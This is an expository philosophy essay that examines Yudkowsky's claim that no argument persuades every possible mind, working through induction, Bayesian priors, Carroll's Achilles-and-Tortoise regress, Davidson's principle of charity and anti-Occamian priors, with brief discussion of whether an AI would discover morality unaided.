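# Can any argument compel every possible mind to accept induction? Priors, epistemic norms and the comparison with morality

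## The 2008 claim that no argument persuades every possible mind

On 26 June 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published *No Universally Compelling Arguments* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He claimed that for every argument, however convincing people find it, at least one possible mind would hear it and remain unpersuaded. He meant this to cover arguments about facts as well as arguments about right and wrong. But readers have used the essay mainly against morality. Chris Hallquist, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013), mentions someone who had encountered it as a decisive refutation of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If the essay did refute moral realism, it would also refute the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, because Yudkowsky's reasoning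 applies equally to both.

### Induction, epistemic norms and priors

Induction means expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of bread. Bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far, and they expect the next similar piece to nourish them too. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what supports this expectation. He recognized two kinds of argument. A demonstrative argument, such as a proof in geometry, establishes only what it would be contradictory to deny, and there is no contradiction in bread that stops nourishing people tomorrow. A probable argument draws on experience, such as the fact that these expectations have come true before, but it assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is what it needs to show. *The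 Problem of Induction* stresses that Hume did not dispute that people reason this way. The difficulty of answering his question about what supports such reasoning is the problem of induction.

People who rely on induction usually think that they ought to. An epistemic norm is a standard for what one ought to believe, such as the rule that belief should be in proportion to the evidence. It does not describe how minds work, so a gambler who ignores it does not refute it. Daniel Steel treats the principle of induction as an epistemic norm in a manuscript whose abstract appears on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy.

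Much of the debate uses the language of probability. A prior is the set of probabilities that a mind assigns before it takes in a given body of evidence. Bayes's rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E as P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), where P(H) is the prior probability of H, P(E|H) is the probability of E if H is true, and P(E) is the sum of P(E|H) × P(H) over all the hypotheses.

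Anna and Ben both know that a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides. Anna thinks the two equally likely, while Ben gives the two-headed coin a probability of only 1 in 100. The coin lands heads. By Bayes's rule, Anna's probability for a two-headed coin rises to (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = 2/3, and Ben's rises to about 2 in 100. Neither has miscalculated. Yudkowsky remarks in *Probability is in the Mind* (2008) that the probabilities are not in the coin itself. They belong to Anna and Ben and reflect what each of them knows or assumes. Bayes's rule determines how these probabilities change with evidence, but not where they should start.

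### Counting the possible minds

The claim builds on *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), which Yudkowsky published a day earlier. It maps mind design space, the set of all physically possible minds. All humans fit into one tiny dot on this map, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much in design. A region around the dot contains enhanced minds that would still be people in some sense, and a wider region contains whatever those might grow into. The rest of the space contains all other possible minds, and Yudkowsky thought that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. He advised readers to distrust sentences that begin "all minds" or "no minds", since people tend to reach them by imagining what they would do in the other mind's place.

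He supported the advice by counting possible minds. If we consider only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits, there are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion possible specifications, a number about 301 billion digits long. Any generalization over all these minds has that many chances to be false, and any claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. "Every mind accepts argument A" is such a generalization, so Yudkowsky concludes in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that it "would seem" some mind does not accept A.

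The number of possible minds gives the claim weaker support than it seems to, because a generalization can cover a huge number of cases and still be true. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can determine correctly, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. His theorem holds for every mind in the trillion-bit collection that a computer could run, even though the number of such minds is astronomical.

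If each of the N possible minds had a small, independent chance p of rejecting A, at least one would almost certainly reject it. The probability that all of them accept A would be (1 − p)^N, which for an N this large is practically zero even when p is one in a trillion. But someone who believes that A compels every mind thinks that p is exactly zero because of something in the nature of minds, and then the formula gives 1. Assuming a positive p therefore assumes the conclusion. The chances are not independent either. Most strings of a trillion bits would describe no mind at all, and a great many of the rest would describe the same mind with irrelevant differences.

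Yudkowsky leaves room for such exceptions in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, where he says that for *almost* any logically consistent property, some possible mind has it. Still, the number of possible minds shifts the burden of proof to anyone who claims that such varied minds all respond alike to one argument.

### Building the mind that disagrees

The essay's other argument, which doesn't rely on large numbers, starts from the premise that a mind is a physical system and that accepting an argument is an event in that system. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* describes a mind in which a certain transistor outputs +3 volts at time T, when the mind has just accepted some persuasive argument. Yudkowsky then imagines a near-copy with a trapdoor under the transistor. At time T a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, which signals refusal. He breaks no law of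 nature, since the builders put him there. The argument could persuade the copy too only if something stopped him, and Yudkowsky imagines a little blue woman, who was not built into the system, appearing from nowhere to strangle him. Yudkowsky concludes that the power to compel belongs to minds and not to arguments.

Without the cartoon, the recipe is as follows.

1. Take any argument A and any mind M that accepts it.
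2. Alter M so that whenever it is about to accept the conclusion of A, it rejects the conclusion instead.
3. The altered system, M*, is physically possible if M was, and its description is only a little longer.

So for every argument, at least one system rejects it. The recipe starts with the argument and then builds a system that rejects it, so different arguments may need different systems.

Two details of the original need repair. First, the grey man acts only once, at time T, so a persuader could try again the next day. The trapdoor should instead open whenever the machine is about to accept the conclusion. Second, a transistor that signals assent may only report what the machine believes. A machine that denied A aloud but relied on it in everything it did would be closer to lying than to disagreeing, so the alteration has to reach whatever stores the machine's beliefs and guides its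 actions. Neither repair requires anything physically strange.

Yudkowsky suspects that people resist the recipe because they picture a ghost in the machine, a core of reasonableness that could judge its own programming mistaken and overrule it. He answers that "the code is not given to the AI; the code is the AI." Engineers could build a machine that reviews its own code, but the review would also be code that they could have written differently.

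A defender of universal arguments can then reply only by denying that M* is a mind. Readers immediately did so. A commenter under *No Universally Compelling Arguments* imagined a computer copy of his own mind, attached to a device that resets it whenever somebody asks whether the sky is blue. He would call the copy a mind and the device something outside it. Phil Goetz, agreeing with another reader, Michael Vassar, objected that Yudkowsky was using "mind" for any computable function, when the word ought to mean a control program that lets an agent achieve goals in the real world. Goetz thought that having to work in the real world narrows the range of minds a good deal. If the minds must also look after themselves and compete for resources, he thought, sufficiently intelligent AIs might end up varying less than human beings do.

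Yudkowsky had met a version of this in October 2007, when a reader suggested in the comments on his essay *A Priori* that any entity which knew enough would conclude that 2 + 2 = 4. Yudkowsky replied that the reader was using the words "entity" and "knows enough" in a way that already assumed the result, and that he could always build a tape recorder that plays "Two and two make five!" forever.

The tape recorder is a poor example to support the claim. If it counts as a mind, then of course some minds can't be persuaded by argument, and nobody had thought otherwise. M* is a better example. If A is the proof of an obscure theorem about prime numbers, a mind that rejects only A could still run a laboratory or a bank, and it would be arbitrary to deny that it is a mind. But if A is the case for trusting induction, the alteration has to change nearly every expectation the machine forms, and it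 is far from obvious that the altered machine would still be capable of anything.

One commenter argued that everyone knows irrational minds are possible, so the serious opponent must be someone who thinks certain arguments would convince any *sufficiently rational* mind. Another answered that most people at least argue as though their arguments should convince anyone. The first commenter's distinction matters more than who holds which view. An argument is compelling to every possible mind if any physically possible mind exposed to it would accept it, and compelling to every competent mind if any mind good at reaching true beliefs from varied evidence would accept it. The grey man example shows that no argument is compelling to every possible mind, but extending that result to competent minds would require establishing that the altered copy is still competent.

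The grey man also has no bearing on who is right. The recipe concerns what causes a system to assent, and M* may be plainly mistaken about A. Immanuel Kant held that the basic moral law binds every rational agent, including those who refuse to acknowledge it. A machine that refuses is therefore not a counterexample to his view, just as a pupil's rejection of a sound proof doesn't refute the theorem.

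### The same claim about priors

*No Universally Compelling Arguments* also moves from single arguments to whole ways of learning from experience. Yudkowsky imagines a Bayesian who has drawn four red balls and one white from a barrel and gives a probability of 5/7 to red on the next draw. He wrote that he could produce another who obeys Bayes's rule but says 2/7, having started with a different belief about the barrel. This second mind answers the complaint about devices added from outside, because nothing interrupts its reasoning and it applies the rule correctly. It differs from the first mind as Ben differs from Anna, but it is more stubborn than Ben.

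In this passage, Yudkowsky replied to philosophers who call Bayesian reasoning arbitrary because, for any conclusion, someone can construct a prior that reaches it from the evidence. He granted that such priors exist but rejected the inference, because it assumes that a justification is worthless unless it can start from no assumptions and persuade any listener. He wrote that wherever people locate "validity or worth or rationality or justification or even objectivity", they cannot make it depend on persuading all physically possible minds.

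A commenter noted that Yudkowsky had often called Bayesian reasoning an "engine of accuracy" and asked how that differed from saying that arguments based on it ought to compel everyone. Another reader replied that Bayesian reasoning is accurate in the way that classical logic is. A thinker can use logic to get from premises to conclusions, and Bayes's rule to get from prior probabilities to later ones, but can always reject the premises or priors.

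The first page of the 2008 essay gives both "the sky is blue" and "murder is wrong" as examples of claims that some possible mind will not accept. In *A Priori*, Yudkowsky had already said much the same of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. The razor's record of success is not enough to defend it, because the hypothesis that it works until 8 October 2007 and then stops fits that record equally well, and the only objection to that hypothesis is that it is more complicated. When Hallquist reread the 2008 essay five years later, he still thought it obvious that Yudkowsky meant to include mathematics and science, though he found too few concrete examples in it.

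The claim applies to scientific arguments as well as moral ones, which limits its use against morality. A critic of morality may hold that a moral judgement is objective only if it could persuade every possible mind. By that standard no scientific judgement is objective either, and few critics of morality want to go that far. If they drop the standard to keep science objective, the essay alone gives them no argument against moral truth, and they need some other difference between morality and science.

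### The hope that an AI would discover morality unaided

Yudkowsky was writing for people interested in what he called Friendly AI, an artificial intelligence that reliably acts for the good of humanity. His stated target was the mistaken hope, held by some of them, that an AI would be good without anyone having to design its goodness. In the more ambitious form of this hope, any sufficiently advanced mind must work out and obey one great moral principle. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* gives the example of the novelist John C. Wright, who spent tens of pages of a science-fiction trilogy on a morality that was supposed to persuade any AI. In the milder form, people build an AI free of human selfishness and wait for it to become virtuous by itself. Yudkowsky says he believed this himself in 1996.

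In the comments, a reader called Roko defended something close to the milder hope. He proposed giving the AI a great deal of knowledge about what humans think is right and wrong, and letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code the AI would be running while it made that judgement, and where the code came from. Roko replied that other code might have written it, influenced by data from the world, in a chain that led back to a programmer by steps no human could follow. Even if so, this doesn't support the hope, because a different first program would have started a different chain, and Roko had given no reason why all such chains should end in the same place.

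Another commenter, prase, inferred that people who can create an AI that says "murder is wrong" can also create one that is just as intelligent and says the opposite. This is close to what philosophers now call the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Roko also disagreed with this. He saw ethics as a way of organizing agents so that the whole system performs well, and argued that an AI that murdered people at random would lose whatever it might have gained from having them around.

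The recipe for M* supports prase only on whether such a machine could exist. How likely anyone is to build one is a separate matter, as a reader signing as Unknown observed in the same thread. Programmers choose assumptions and ways of arguing that they themselves find acceptable, rather than picking designs at random from mind design space, so Unknown expected their machines to reach acceptable conclusions. That forecast concerns what engineers will build, whereas Wright's principle was supposed to hold for any advanced mind, whoever built it and for whatever purpose, so a single capable dissenter is enough to refute it.

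## What a mind must already have before an argument can move it

The machine M* rejects an argument because its builders tampered with it. Lewis Carroll, the mathematician who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, described a similar failure without tampering. In his short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a tortoise grants every premise that Achilles asks for and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's 2017 introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, but philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. Yudkowsky discussed it on 1 July 2008, five days after he published his claim about persuasion.

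### Achilles and the Tortoise

The Tortoise chooses a small piece of the first proof in Euclid's geometry:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles thinks that anyone who accepts premises A and B must accept the conclusion Z. The Tortoise gets him to admit that a reader might accept A and B but doubt that Z follows from them. The Tortoise then takes that reader's position and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z.

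Achilles asks him to grant the point he doubts as an extra premise:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants C once Achilles has written it in his notebook. But a reader could accept A, B and C and still doubt that Z follows from them, so Achilles needs another premise, D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D too but still hesitates over Z. Achilles warns him that Logic will "take you by the throat". The Tortoise tells him to write down what Logic requires, and this becomes premise E. Months later the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far and expects several million more.

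The extra premises don't help because the Tortoise still doesn't infer Z from A, B and "if A and B, then Z". Logicians call the rule for this inference modus ponens. Premise C states that Z follows from A and B, but the Tortoise would have to apply modus ponens to use it, and the same is true of D and E.

Achilles made his mistake early, when he agreed that a reader who rejects C is under no logical necessity to accept Z. Z follows from A and B alone, so writing C in the notebook does not make the argument more valid. The Tortoise is therefore already wrong to accept A and B but not Z. Achilles could truthfully tell him so, but that would not make him accept Z.

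### Rules that a mind carries out

In *Created Already In Motion* (2008), Yudkowsky calls what the Tortoise lacks a "dynamic", meaning something that happens inside a thinking system, as opposed to data that the system stores. The Tortoise needs a dynamic that adds Y to his beliefs whenever they include both X and "if X, then Y". A rock has no such dynamic, so it would never conclude anything, however many premises a person recited to it. Yudkowsky had already used the rock in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, where he said that stripping a mind of every assumption would produce a rock rather than the perfectly neutral judge some people hope for.

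A reader who signed as Ari objected that the Tortoise could repeat his trick by asking for another dynamic telling him to run the original one, then another telling him to run that. Yudkowsky answered that "dynamics don't say things; they do things." This is a good answer because the regress depends on statements that the Tortoise can write down and then fail to act on. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, illustrate the difference with two machines. An old mechanical calculator adds correctly although it stores no statement of the rules of addition. A modern computer does store the rules of its programs, but it can follow them only because its hardware works by other rules that it doesn't store, since a machine that had to look up every rule before following it could never start.

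*Created Already In Motion* makes the same point about action. A mind that concludes that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is "fuzzle", a word Yudkowsky invented, won't do it unless it also has a dynamic that sends whatever it labels "fuzzle" to the system controlling its movements. Convincing it that acting on such labels is itself fuzzle only adds another label. One commenter read "fuzzle" as "morally right". Another pointed out that, as described, the word means no more than "chosen", since everything an agent decides to do goes to its action system. The example shows that a mind can reach a conclusion without acting on it, but it doesn't settle whether a mind could do so with a conclusion it understood to be moral.

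### Learning a rule by training

Philosophers have argued over the same difficulty since the 1970s, when the logician Saul Kripke used it against W. V. O. Quine, who had held that people can revise their logic much as they revise a scientific theory. Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, retell Kripke's example. A reasonable and cooperative person can't get from a statement about all things of a kind to a statement about one of them. She believes that all ravens are black and knows that there is a raven in a closed box, but she can't say what colour it is. A friend tells her that every universal statement implies each of its instances. She believes the friend but still can't say what colour the raven is, because she would have to apply the new principle to the statement about ravens, and that is another step from all to one.

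In *What the Tortoise Said to Kripke*, Padró (2015) gave the name "adoption problem" to a difficulty with some rules of inference. People who already infer by such a rule don't need to adopt it, and people who don't infer by it can't adopt it by accepting a principle.

Devitt and Roberts think a person can learn to infer by a new principle, with practice. A high jumper who wants to learn the Fosbury flop reads the instructions, follows them clumsily, and trains until the jump is automatic. With a coach to correct her, the woman with the raven could train herself to infer in the same way. Padró excludes such training because she wants to know whether accepting the principle is enough by itself. Devitt and Roberts reply that by her standard nobody could learn to type or play chess from instructions either.

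Both sides agree that the premise alone is not enough, which is all Yudkowsky needs. Their dispute does limit what follows from this, because a mind that no argument can reach may still change through training, or through surgery or a bump on the head, which Devitt and Roberts also mention. But a coach can work through only so many examples about ravens and loaves, so the learner must be able to extend the pattern to cases the coach never mentioned, which a rock can't do. In *How to Adopt a Logic*, Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) argue that a thinker with some basic reasoning skills can adopt new logical rules, although the basic skills themselves can't be adopted.

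### Deduction in the same position as induction

Hume asked what supports induction but did not question demonstrative argument. Carroll's dialogue shows that argument can't bring a mind to accept deduction either if it doesn't already. Hallquist, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, gives this as a reason to think the problem of induction is not a real problem, since it would make as much sense to ask what justifies deduction.

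That goes too far. Suppose Achilles tries again with bread. His premise A is now that bread of this kind has always nourished people, and his conclusion Z is that the next piece will too. The Tortoise accepts A but hesitates over Z, so Achilles offers him C: if bread of this kind has always nourished people, the next piece will. Unlike the C in the Euclid case, which was a truth of logic, this one could be false, and the Tortoise can refuse to grant it without contradicting anything he has said. Deduction and induction are alike in that no premise can give either to a mind that lacks it. But Hume wanted to know what supports C when C could be false, and Carroll's regress doesn't answer that.

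### What counts as a competent mind

In a discussion of Hallquist's post on the website LessWrong, one commenter suggested that people were using "compelling" in two senses. Hallquist meant compelling to every possible mind, while the people troubled by the post's claim meant compelling to every competent mind, or in the commenter's words any "sufficiently sane/intelligent" one. The commenter expected all such minds to eventually accept relativity and quantum mechanics, at least as approximations.

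Another reader objected that "sufficiently sane" seems to mean only that a mind uses modus ponens, has inductive priors and otherwise reasons as we do. If so, the claim that our arguments persuade all sane minds is empty, and anyone could make a similar one about anything. The reader imagined someone insisting that all minds find ice cream delicious, because anything that doesn't must lack some property of a real mind.

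The reply defined competence as a tendency to draw true conclusions from a wide variety of evidence. This definition includes no rule of inference. People believe that modus ponens leads from truths to truths, so they predict that competent minds will use it, but the prediction could in principle be wrong. Similarly, a "strong" chess player means one who regularly beats a range of opponents, not one who castles early, though a coach may be sure that all strong players do.

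The reply succeeds as a definition, but to apply it we have to judge which of a mind's conclusions are true, and we judge by our own methods. Anyone can check a single forecast by looking at whether the next ball is red, but inferring a mind's general tendency from its past successes requires induction. The result also depends on which situations we test the mind in. Another commenter in the same thread observed that minds which expect patterns to reverse would do well in worlds where patterns reverse, though the commenter doubted that such a world makes sense in the long run. The definition therefore has to mean competence in worlds like ours, and we know what ours is like largely through induction.

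The definition also allows exceptions, because it requires only a tendency. The version of M* that rejects only one theorem about primes therefore counts as competent, so the proof of that theorem doesn't compel every competent mind. Hallquist imagined minds that cope well with the world but that no evidence could persuade on one question, such as the age of the earth. Restricting the claim to competent minds therefore makes it true of few individual arguments.

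A competent mind does seem to need some general ways of reasoning. A mind that hardly ever used modus ponens would go wrong about almost everything. One commenter described a mind that wants to live, knows that a certain drink will kill it, and concludes that it should have the drink. Such a mind would soon die. Even so, competent minds can reject modus ponens as a principle. Fairbank and Hlobil point out that advocates of a system called the Logic of Paradox do so. If these logicians learn that the library closes when it snows and that it is snowing, they presumably still conclude that the library is closed. Competence seems to require that a mind usually reason by modus ponens, but not that it believe the rule holds without exception.

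### Whether a mind could break most of the rules

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to think that a system that broke most rules of inference might have no beliefs at all. His argument grew out of his work on interpretation, in which he asked how someone could build a theory of what speakers mean by observing their linguistic behaviour (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Davidson*).

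A traveller who doesn't know the local language notices that people say a certain sentence when it starts to rain. It may mean "it is raining", but only if they believe that it is raining, and she has little evidence of their beliefs except what they say and do. She can make progress only by assuming that they are mostly right about their surroundings and that their beliefs mostly fit together. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, quotes Davidson's remark that we can't make sense of other people without finding "a great deal of reason and truth in them".

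The constitutive objection adds to this claim about interpreters that being rational and right to a good degree is part of what it is to have beliefs. Suppose that engineers label one state of a machine "believes it is raining". The machine enters this state as often in sunshine as in rain. While in it, the machine doesn't expect wet streets or take shelter, and it is no less likely to enter the state labelled "believes it is not raining". Nothing about the machine makes the engineers' label more accurate than "believes that 7 is prime". A machine that lacked only one of these connections might have a mistaken belief about rain, but this one lacks them all and so has no belief about rain.

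Some philosophers apply a similar idea to single words, holding that to understand "if" or "all" is to be able to infer by the rules for those words. On this view, the Tortoise does not understand "if", so he does not really accept anything when he says that he grants C. Padró thinks that this only moves the difficulty, because we can now ask how anyone comes to understand "if". Boghossian and Wright agree that understanding matters, but in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (2024) they still conclude that nobody can freely adopt certain basic rules. Fairbank and Hlobil explain that this is because, for some logical words, any statement of the rules has to use the words themselves. They also mention a problem for this view of understanding. If people who reject a basic rule thereby mean something different by "if", it is hard to see how logicians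 could really disagree about that rule.

The constitutive objection rules out the rock, the tape recorder and any system that breaks the rules wholesale as minds. It doesn't rule out the machine that rejects one theorem or the mind that won't change its view of the earth's age, because both have many true, connected beliefs. It also doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's Bayesian, which assigns red a probability of only 2/7, because that mind applies Bayes's rule correctly.

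A mind that expected every pattern it had ever noticed to reverse is harder to classify. It could do arithmetic and describe the table in front of it, but it isn't clear that it would have our concept of a table without expecting, as we do, that a table will stay solid and be there when we look back. Davidson's phrase "a great deal" is too vague to decide the case.

The step from interpretation to the nature of minds is also open to doubt. In *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Ellis attributes a view of interpretation to Davidson but finds little explicit justification for it in Davidson's work, and argues that what justification there is already depends on that view. One might also suspect that the whole objection is about words. Davidson himself said that whether animals have beliefs is unimportant in itself because "one can use words as one pleases", a remark quoted at the head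 of *Demystifying Davidson* (Hutto and Satne, 2018). In the LessWrong discussion, one reader called it a dodge to say that whatever our arguments fail to convince is not a mind.

The objection is substantive because a mind can disagree with us about induction only if it has beliefs about what will happen. A system without such beliefs is unaffected by arguments, but it doesn't disagree with them. This weakens Yudkowsky's claim in the extreme cases, where he can say only that some system is unmoved, not that some mind disagrees. But the system can do the same things whether or not we call it a mind. One commenter in the same discussion proposed to count anything effective enough to threaten human values as sufficiently intelligent, which would include the flu virus. Another sarcastically pointed out that the virus can't be taught mathematics.

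### True, justified and persuasive

A claim's truth depends on how things are, whether someone is justified in believing it depends on their reasons and evidence, and whether an argument for it is persuasive depends on what happens in the minds that hear it. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths from childbed fever fell steeply. He was right that washing prevented the disease, and he had good evidence, but many doctors were unconvinced. Someone with one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery is justified in thinking that the ticket will lose, even if it wins. A skilled fraudster can persuade people of something false that they have no good reason to believe.

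Carroll's regress concerns persuasion, and it affects bad rules in the same way as good ones. A machine might infer "it rained" from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet", ignoring the possibility that somebody washed the street. Its rule is invalid, but the machine is as much "in motion" as one that uses modus ponens, and nobody could have installed the rule by adding a premise. A commenter under *Created Already In Motion* correctly objected that a mind's having to start somewhere doesn't show that it starts in the right place. Yudkowsky's essay explains why the Tortoise can't be argued into using modus ponens, but we need a further reason to show that he ought to use it.

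### Whether the claim defeats itself

If no argument persuades every possible mind, then Yudkowsky's argument for that claim doesn't either. The claim is still consistent, in the same way that "no book pleases everyone" can be true in a book that some people dislike. Yudkowsky expects some possible minds to reject his argument, and if it persuaded all of them, it would be a counterexample to its own conclusion.

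A related complaint is that "Every argument fails to persuade some mind" is a generalization over all minds, which he advises us to distrust. But the claim generalizes over arguments. It is true if, for each argument, there is at least one M* that rejects it, whatever the other minds are like.

A real conflict appears only if we add that nobody is justified in believing a claim unless some argument for it would persuade every possible mind. Then nobody could be justified in believing Yudkowsky's claim if it were true. But no argument for this added standard would persuade every possible mind either, so anyone who uses it to dismiss moral beliefs would have to dismiss the standard as well.

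## Minds that share the rules of probability but not our priors

M* and the Tortoise each fail to follow some rule that the rest of us follow. The rival Bayesian in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* follows all our rules and differs from us only in its prior, yet after drawing four reds and one white from a barrel, it gives red a probability of only 2/7. How much such minds can disagree with us therefore depends on how strange a prior can be while still obeying the laws of probability.

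### Forecasting the next ball

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky admits that Bayes's rule does not solve the problem of induction by itself, and he uses an urn to show why. Someone has drawn nine balls from it, three red and six white. If we believe that the maker of the urn picked a number between 0 and 1 at random and gave every ball that probability of being red, the probability that the tenth ball is red is 4/11. If we believe instead that the urn began with ten red and ten white balls, then seven red and four white remain, so the probability is 7/11.

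The figure of 4/11 comes from a formula named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Call the unknown probability of red p. For any given p, the probability of drawing r reds and w whites in a particular order is p^r × (1 − p)^w. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, this comes to r! × w! / (r + w + 1)!, where r! means r × (r − 1) × ... × 1. To get the probability that the next ball is red, we work out the same average with one more red and divide it by the original average. Nearly everything cancels:

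P(next red) = (r + 1) / (r + w + 2)

After three reds and six whites, the probability that the next draw is red is 4/11. After four reds and one white, it is 5/7, as Yudkowsky's more familiar Bayesian forecasts.

A mind that is sure the barrel began with six red balls and six white ones will see the same five balls and give the next one a 2/7 chance of being red, because two red and five white are left. A card player reasons the same way when he has seen three aces and expects fewer from the rest of the pack, and everyone would think him foolish if he expected more. If the barrel did begin with six of each, the mind that says 2/7 is right and the one that says 5/7 is making poor bets.

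A mind can also learn nothing from the draws about the balls still in the urn. Yudkowsky's *Inductive Bias* (2007) borrows an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, in which a monkey fills an urn with ten balls, choosing red each time with probability 1/4. If the first three balls drawn are red, the probability that the fourth is red is still 1/4, because the monkey chose each ball separately. Someone who knows how the monkey filled the urn expected 2.5 red balls in total before the draws and now expects 4.75, the three she has seen plus a quarter of the remaining seven. But however many balls she draws, she learns nothing about the ones that remain.

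A mind with no initial leaning towards any pattern, which gave every possible sequence of balls the same probability, would learn nothing from the balls it saw. Its probability for the next ball would stay at 1/2, just as that of the woman who knows about the monkey stays at 1/4. *Inductive Bias* therefore concludes that all learning from experience needs some initial slant, which can help or harm depending on whether it suits the world.

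### Priors over whole sequences

Suppose one mind knows that a ten-ball urn holds five red and five white balls, while another thinks the maker picked the probability of red at random. Before any draws, both give each ball a probability of 1/2 of being red. After three reds, the first gives the next ball a probability of 2/7 of being red, and the second gives it 4/5. Since they started with the same probability for each ball but updated in opposite directions, their priors must contain more than that probability.

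*Priors as Mathematical Objects* (2007), Yudkowsky's follow-up, explains that the prior is a set of probabilities for whole sequences of draws. Any rule for forecasting the next ball gives the probability of a sequence when its forecasts for each draw are multiplied together. Under Laplace's rule, the probability of red, white, white, red, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/60. Ten draws have 1,024 possible sequences, and a table of their probabilities would contain everything the rule implies about those draws.

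This makes it easy to produce perverse priors. A reader of the essay wrote a few lines of code that give white the probability that Laplace's rule gives red. The reversed rule gives red a probability of (w + 1) / (r + w + 2), which after four reds and one white is again 2/7, but this time without any belief about how many balls the barrel held. This is what Yudkowsky calls an anti-Laplacian prior, on which each occurrence of an outcome makes the next less probable.

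| Prior | Red on the first draw | Red after 4 red, 1 white | Red after 5 red, 1 white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown probability of red, all values equally likely | 1/2 | 5/7 | 3/4 |
| Barrel of 6 red and 6 white | 1/2 | 2/7 | 1/6 |
| Each ball red with probability 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Laplace's rule reversed | 1/2 | 2/7 | 1/4 |

Bayes's rule forces something that looks like induction on most of these minds. *Justifying Induction* (2010), a post on LessWrong, considers the hypothesis that the sun will rise on each of the next 10,000 days. If the hypothesis is true, the sun will certainly rise tomorrow. When it does, Bayes's rule divides the hypothesis's probability by the probability of that sunrise, so the hypothesis becomes more likely unless the sunrise was already certain. The post points out that the same reasoning doesn't work for a single future case, since seeing a black crow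 today may make seeing one tomorrow more or less likely, depending on the prior.

An observation can make a generalisation more probable while making its next instance less probable. In the barrel of six red and six white balls, the probability that the first three balls are all red starts at 6/12 × 5/11 × 4/10 = 1/11. After one red it doubles to 2/11, although the probability of red on the next draw has fallen from 1/2 to 5/11. A commenter under *Justifying Induction* added that tomorrow's sunrise would equally support the hypothesis that the sun will rise tomorrow and never again. Similarly, the probability of one red followed by two whites doubles after the first red, from 3/22 to 3/11. Bayes's rule only removes the sequences that begin with white and scales up the others in proportion. The prior alone determines which of the remaining sequences are more probable.

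### How far a prior can favour complexity

Yudkowsky says that mind design space also contains anti-Occamian priors, which favour complex hypotheses over simpler ones. Probability theory limits such priors, as Qiaochu Yuan described in a comment on zulupineapple's post *Against Occam's Razor* (2018).

Any prior over an endless list of hypotheses, at most one of which is true, must give low probabilities to very complex hypotheses. The probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so fewer than a million hypotheses can have a probability above one in a million. Any hypothesis more complex than all of these must have a probability of one in a million or less. The same argument works for any other threshold above zero, however small.

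This result is weak for two reasons raised in the same thread. Yuan noted that "complexity" can mean anything in the proof. If someone numbered the hypotheses by drawing lots, those with very high numbers would also have to be improbable, so the proof does not single out simplicity in any ordinary sense. In reply, zulupineapple observed that people could write down only finitely many hypotheses in the lifetime of the universe, and that a prior over those can favor complex hypotheses over simple ones as strongly as we like.

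The question came up again on LessWrong in 2023, when a reader doubted that an anti-Occamian prior could exist. The reader measured complexity in bits, the number of binary digits needed to state a hypothesis, and gave much the same proof as Yuan. The reader also tried to get around the proof by making the total probability of all hypotheses of each length three times that of all hypotheses one bit shorter. These totals would grow without limit, so their sum would exceed 1 unless they were all zero, which would leave the mind with no opinions to revise.

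Another reader answered with a valid prior that favors complexity. It takes the N simplest hypotheses, for some absurdly large N, and gives the most complex of them a probability of 1/2, the next most complex 1/4, and so on down to the simplest, which gets 1/2^N. The remaining 1/2^N is divided among all other hypotheses. The decline that Yuan's proof requires happens only beyond the Nth hypothesis, which no mind would ever reach if N were large enough. The reader suspected that a brain might be too small to use such a prior when N is enormous, but conceded that this was not a strict argument, because no computer of any size can fully carry out the usual ideal version of Occam's razor either.

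A third participant imagined a world that at every step does the opposite of what an ideal predictor with a preference for simple explanations expects. A mind that believed in this world would distrust any theory that had fitted the past well. Someone objected that this hypothesis looks simple, since it takes only a sentence to state. The same person answered that no computer program could work out what such a world does next, so the hypothesis isn't simple if simple hypotheses are short programs.

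Yuan's limit also applies to hypotheses one at a time. Suppose a mind divides a probability of 1 per cent equally among ten simple hypotheses, and the other 99 per cent equally among a billion complicated ones. Each simple hypothesis then has a probability of one in a thousand, and each complicated one less than one in a billion. This mind follows Occam's razor whenever it compares a simple hypothesis with a complicated one, yet it is 99 per cent sure that the true explanation is complicated.

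### How far a prior can run against repetition

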